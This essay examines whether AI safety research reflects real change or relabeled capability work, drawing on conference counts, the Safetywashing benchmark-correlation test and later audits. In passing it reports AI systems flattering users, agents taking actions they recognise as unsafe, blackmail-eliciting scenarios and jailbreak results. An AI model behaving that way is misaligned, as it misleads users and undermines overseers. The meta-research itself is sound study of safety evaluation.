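IASEAI published 58 items in its proceedings in July 2026, ranging from a Google DeepMind test of whether advanced models can act stealthily to a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. The Google DeepMind paper, whose authors include Rohin Shah, is the kind of work on dangerous capabilities that the bigger conferences hardly ever publish. ICLR and ICML had 999 safety papers in the same year, so IASEAI has so far added a meeting place without changing where most of the research appears.

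### Safety and ethics remain apart

The boundary of safety has widened, but the evidence suggests that it mostly hasn't taken in researchers who study bias and discrimination. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper by the share of its matched safety and ethics keywords that were safety keywords. A paper that matches only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", scores 1, and one that matches only ethics keywords scores 0. They then scored authors based on their papers and looked at who wrote with whom.

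Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Safety authors were working with another safety author in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics authors with another ethics author in 68.2% of theirs. The overall figure is higher than either because a collaboration between the two fields lowers both fields' percentages but counts only once in the total.

The method itself creates some of this separation. Each paper's score counts toward everyone who wrote it, so co-authors would tend to match even in a field with no divide. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had mixed scores, which suggests a less clear split than the headline figure does. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of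 that concentration would exist without any divide. Better evidence of a divide is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five links or fewer, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

Silva and Oduro found only 63 of their 2,182 safety papers at the three ethics conferences, while about two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the machine-learning and NLP conferences. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

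Silva and Oduro made their count to test whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people. Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names a Black community. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definition classes most work on bias as ethics. They therefore also examined the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and found that only three describe racial harm as a safety issue. Some of the others, presented as ethics work, showed that filters for toxic language, a common safeguard, work badly for speakers of African American English.

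The term "AI safety" now covers much of the work of robustness and interpretability researchers, who share conferences and methods with the newer safety community. It covers far less of the research on discrimination, though that harm is often better documented.

### What an abstract can't show

Both counts are vulnerable to relabeling because the classifier uses only titles and abstracts, which is where an author would put the new label. If Ines added her paragraph on aligned AI to her abstract, the classifier could put her film-review paper in the safety class instead of the reliability class, even though its results would be the same.

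Silva and Oduro took some precautions. They told the model to keep general improvements in reliability out of the safety class, and in a second stage it rated how central safety was to each paper. It dropped those that mentioned safety only in passing, which removed 990 of the 3,172 candidates. This stage should catch a token sentence about harm, but it was also their least reliable. They measured agreement between their model and a second one with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

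κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models agreed 85% of the time, but κ was only 0.46, which implies chance agreement of about 72%. Chance agreement is this high because most papers pass. Another measure, less sensitive to such lopsided results, was 0.79. When the models disagreed about a paper's motivation, one of the study's authors sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. But the author had read the same abstracts as the models, so neither could have noticed an unchanged experiment described in new words.

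Silva and Oduro count some papers as safety research even though the researchers did not reword them to fit. Their rules include interpretability research that gives general insight into how models work, even if it uses a toy model and names no danger. Of the papers they count as safety research, 37% describe no harm. A grammar study by an NLP researcher with no interest in AI safety might qualify, but that would reflect a wider definition of safety research rather than relabeling. The count also includes papers by people who really have changed their research, and it does not separate them from the rest.

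Another way to find safety papers is to follow citations. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, Corm started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude keep the ones that were clearly about safety, which left a database of nearly 4,000. Corm, a former trader new to the field, had the impression that most of these papers serve academic careers more than they reduce the danger from AI. Selecting by citation also doesn't reliably exclude papers that are only presented as safety work, since researchers can add three references as well as a sentence about safety in the abstract.

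## Testing whether the work changed or only its label

Rewording an abstract is easier than changing a test score, so *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. The aim was to find out whether a model that does well on a safety benchmark is safer or just more capable. The idea came from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who had also co-written the 2021 agenda "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety".

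### How the test works

Ren and colleagues began with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, such as exam questions, school mathematics and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. If z stands for a model's rescaled scores and w for the weights, its capability score is

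w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by their results on a safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

Four invented models and two capability benchmarks are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Model | Exam | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreaks resisted |
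|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.76 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.38 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 1.00 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 30 | 1.13 | 70 | 50 |

The exam scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 18.7, so D's 90 becomes 1.60. D's 30 in mathematics is exactly average and becomes 0. With two positively correlated columns the weights always come out equal, at 0.707, so D's capability score is 0.707 × 1.60 = 1.13. The agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation,

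ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the truthfulness test, B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. On the jailbreak test every model is two places away from its capability rank, so Σd² is 16 and ρ is −60%.

If real models behaved like these four, a company that trained a larger model could expect a better truthfulness score even if nobody there had worked on truthfulness. It could then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

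### The results in 2024

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, all now old. They counted a correlation below 40% as low. A higher score means a safer model on every benchmark in this selection of their results.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long stories | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
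| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| AdvGLUE | Coping with typos and swapped words | 65.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning the public's votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks found by automatic search | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
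| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Many researchers treated MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measures of alignment, but they measure how much people, or a model standing in for them, like a chatbot's answers. Ren and colleagues compared these benchmarks' correlations with capability to the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, 67.5%, and concluded that they were effectively capability tests.

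That comparison is slightly unfair, because any benchmark tends to correlate more strongly with a combined score than with another single benchmark. If the combined score accounts for 71% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark should correlate with it at about √0.71, or 84%. By that standard, MT-Bench is close to a capability test, Chatbot Arena less so. The sample of 26 models was also small, so a measured correlation of 62% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 30% to 80%, and models from the same family are not independent evidence.

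The negative results show that general progress made some problems worse. More capable models flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Scores on ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI also moved in opposite directions as models became more capable, perhaps because ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right and MACHIAVELLI tests what it does. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports a similar gap in several of them, with agents identifying an action as unsafe and taking it anyway.

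AdvGLUE resembles Ines's research on misspelled film reviews. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary language tasks it was built from, so adding typos hardly changed what the test measured. By contrast, resistance to changes of up to 8/255 in an image's pixels had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy. That benchmark easily passes the safetywashing test, although Carlini has doubts about the problem it measures. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

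Even the choice of formula can decide the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds two things together. For answers given with confidence c, of which a share p are right, it is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

A model that assigns 70% confidence to its answers and is right 70% of the time gets a Brier score of 0 + 0.21, while one that assigns 95% and is right 95% of the time gets 0 + 0.0475. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second looks more than four times better because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that uses only the first term, calibration error.

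### Later checks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that could not rank the models reliably. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative. Refusal, by contrast, had little to do with capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

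They also devised a test for whether a single benchmark is mislabelled. They take the average strength of its correlations with benchmarks of another concept and subtract the average strength of its correlations with other benchmarks of the concept it is labelled with. A positive result suggests the other label fits better. For accuracy on BBQ, which supposedly measures bias, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because of prejudice or careless reasoning. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a new model.

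Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which may affect scores on many benchmarks at once. They found that benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did, so two safety tests may agree partly because they use the same kind of grader.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents and gives the strongest reason to be cautious about any single correlation. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges which were unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69, higher than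 five of the 21 models tested.

F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test, down from 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested just nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks also disappeared with more models: their correlation was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. A benchmark's correlation with capability therefore depends on the scoring formula and on which models are in the sample.

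On AgentHarm, another of the four, a model counts as safe if it tries to carry out a harmful task and fails. An incompetent model can therefore score as safe, so a benchmark on which more capable models score worse is not necessarily measuring anything more useful than one on which they score better. The audit also supports the view that safety is a subject of its own. Models from different companies with similar knowledge scores behaved considerably differently under jailbreaks and in fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail.

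### Why a correlated benchmark does not show relabeling

A high correlation in how a group of models performed on a test doesn't show that a researcher relabeled their work from one paper to the next, because it can arise for reasons unrelated to how the researchers who use the test describe themselves.

QuALITY has the highest correlation in the table. Ren and colleagues say many methods developed for scalable oversight with such data are repackaged capability work. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a model's own score on QuALITY as progress in oversight. It does not apply to the debate experiments by Bowman's group, which used the same stories but scored the human judge instead of the model.

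A benchmark can also measure something distinct from capability at first and stop doing so later. ANLI is a collection of sentence pairs selected because they fooled the best models of the day, such as BERT. By 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%, but it may have measured a separate weakness when it was new, and a researcher who chose it then was not relabeling their work.

How people use a benchmark also matters. An engineer who compares two training methods on one model can learn something about calibration from the Brier score, because the model's accuracy may hardly change. Ren and colleagues accept this but do not expect such practices to last. Robustness researchers once used measures that controlled for a model's general ability, but later papers dropped them.

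Their test also leaves out interpretability, the largest subject in both conference counts, because it had no well-established benchmarks. They suggest that capability work comes to be called safety because a safety team wrote it, a company wants good publicity, or an applicant wants a grant. All three reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not measure how often any of them applies.

The method could also be applied to researchers, though this would take more work. Someone would have to collect each newcomer's papers from before and after the move, note the main measure of success in each, and calculate how strongly it correlates with capability among models of the same period. If a researcher moved from measures that rise with capability to ones that do not, her work probably changed and not only its label. Someone would still have to read the papers to find out whether the new measures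 had anything to do with a serious harm.

### How other sciences have studied redirection

Nanotechnology had a very similar argument two decades ago. In 2003 the US Congress had just earmarked $2.4 billion for it, and Eric Drexler, who had popularized the word, complained that "work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology", according to *nano a gigantic label* (2003). Drexler was hardly neutral, since he had founded the field's leading think tank, and he didn't give a count of the relabeled work.

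Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, followed five groups in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials, the central groups, first widened the definition of the field to attract money and prestige. The money drew in scientists, entrepreneurs and service companies, some of whom widened the definition further. The original groups then feared for their identity and their share of the resources, and narrowed it again.

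The definition of AI safety may also have widened and then begun to narrow. Hendrycks and his co-authors widened it in 2021, and in 2024 he and another group proposed counting research goals as safety only if experiments can separate them from general capability. The Alignment Journal has also chosen a narrow scope. But two examples don't establish a cycle. A study like Grodal's would need definitions, funding calls and claims of membership from every group, including those that stayed out, over at least ten years. It could show how the definition changed, but not whether researchers in the field changed their experiments.

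Economists have tried to measure how much money it takes to redirect a scientist. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, compared the topics of targeted research calls from the US National Institutes of Health with the earlier work of scientists who might have applied. Similarity between the two affected whether scientists applied far more than the size of the grant did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). A draft abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a small change of direction would cost four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no figure but still describes the costs as large. It adds that the money may be well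 spent, because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

Machine-learning researchers can probably switch topics more easily than medical researchers, who have laboratories, animals and patients to consider. But if the two groups behave at all similarly, most applicants for safety grants already worked on something close to the advertised topic, and winning a grant is poor evidence of a change. To repeat Myers's study, an economist would need the rejected proposals and the sums on offer, both of which funders hold, and a list of people who could have applied but did not. To find out whether the money changed the research, the economist would also have to compare what successful and narrowly unsuccessful applicants published some years later.

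"The Pivot Penalty in Research" (*Nature*, 2025) measures how far scientists move by comparing the journals they cite in a new paper with the ones they cited before. Scores range from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for no overlap. Across millions of papers, work tended to have less impact the further its authors had moved from their earlier research.

In a field changing as fast as machine learning, a rise or fall in citations is weak evidence of whether a newcomer to safety changed the direction of her work. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of machine-learning researchers during the rise of deep learning, found that those who stuck rigidly to their old directions kept publishing but produced less influential work, an effect that built up gradually over a decade.

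The distance measure is more promising than the citation counts, but it would need to be changed. A reviewer of an earlier version questioned the decision to compare journals instead of fields (The Unjournal, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The problem is worse in AI because a handful of conferences publish nearly everything. Ines could go from film reviews to email agents while citing the same three conferences, and her score would be close to 0. A version for AI would have to compare the individual papers that researchers cite, or the text of their methods sections, and leave out the introductions, which relabeling would change most.

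### The cases side by side

Nobody has yet done any of these studies on AI safety. There are only individual cases, which the same five features can at least help arrange. The entries are judgements based on published papers, interviews and announcements.

| Case | Question | Threat model | Method | Measure of success | Audience | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | New | New | Partly kept | New | Wider | Real change, in about half his work by late 2025 |
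| Robustness researchers who took up jailbreaks | New | New, often vague | Partly kept | New, less exact | Wider | Real change |
| Robustness researchers who kept the pixel limit | Same | Same | Same | Same | Unknown | Moved boundary |
| NLP interpretability before 2021 | Same | Mostly none | Same | Same | Grew by itself | Moved boundary |
| NLP researchers who adopted the word "mechanistic" | Often the same | Unknown | Mostly kept | Unknown | Wider | Unknown; varies by paper |
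| Saphra, Geva and Sajjad | Partly new | Unknown | Kept | Partly new | Wider | Signs of real change |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | New | More explicit | Partly new | New | Much the same | Real change within safety |
| Bowman | New | New | Kept | New | New | Real change |
| NLP papers on training with preferences | Mostly the same | Often missing | Partly new | Mostly the same | Same | A word changed its meaning |
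| NLP researchers who study bias | Same | Same | Same | Same | Mostly separate | Moved boundary, if discrimination counts |
| Schulman at Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sutskever on the Superalignment team | New | New | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Real change of aim, results unknown |
| OpenAI's work on RLHF for products | Disputed | Disputed | Scaled up | Human preference | Customers added | Disputed |

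Most of the table's gaps are in the rows about company staff. Bowman and Carlini look like the clearest movers partly because they explained themselves in public and kept publishing. An engineer at OpenAI who changed just as much might leave no public record. The table also contains no confirmed case of relabeling, but this is weak evidence that relabeling is rare. People who relabel their work have no reason to announce it, and finding them would require comparing old and new papers by researchers nobody has interviewed.

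### Does the label still matter?

People who think "AI safety" has lost its meaning can now cite measurements. Silva and Oduro judged that most of the papers another team had classed as safety did not belong in that category, and Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently.

Desai and colleagues do not draw that conclusion from their own results, because a broad subject can have largely unrelated parts. A hospital can be excellent at surgery and bad at preventing infections, and "patient safety" is still a meaningful phrase. A reader learns very little from the label alone in a title, but it is no vaguer than most scientific terms when the harm and the attacker are stated, as in the work on email agents.

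A different reply is that the newcomers never had to change fields. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that AI safety continues the ordinary engineering that made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safer. They searched two databases in November 2023, added papers by following citations, and screened nearly 2,800 results down to 383. The most common risk in those papers was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction. They see close parallels with older fields. For instance, keeping a learning robot within limits resembles control theory, and making a classifier reliable resembles reliability engineering. They also worry that defining the field by extinction risk drives away people who could help and makes the public suspicious of safety measures in general.

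Their history is right about a lot of robustness research, and it explains why so many researchers in the table could stay where they were. But their search terms included every form of the word "robust", so they were bound to find many papers on noisy data. They also kept a paper only if its stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI, which a relabeled paper would also state.

In the 2024 results, scores on a standard robustness test made up of naturally confusing photographs correlated 97.9% with ordinary image accuracy. Better performance on such photographs could well prevent accidents, and an engineer would be right to call that safety. But this performance also seems to improve with any better model, so a safety funder has little reason to pay for work on it.

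Perhaps it doesn't matter whether the work changed or only its label, as long as the results are useful. Hewitt and Liang's control for probes is useful to safety researchers even though it came from a study of grammar. Ren and colleagues also largely disregard motive, since their test doesn't depend on why anyone built a benchmark. They add the condition that the work should improve safety more than it improves everything else, because a more capable model is also more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

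This seems right for judging finished research, since the maintainer of a program can repair a flaw without caring why Carlini looked for it. It is less helpful for deciding what to support next, when there are no results to judge. Motive matters more then, because it affects what a researcher will do if the safe choice and the useful one conflict, and Ngo's complaint about safety rationalisations is a reason to ask about it. A funder with two hundred proposals that all promise safer AI has to ask what each applicant would count as failure.
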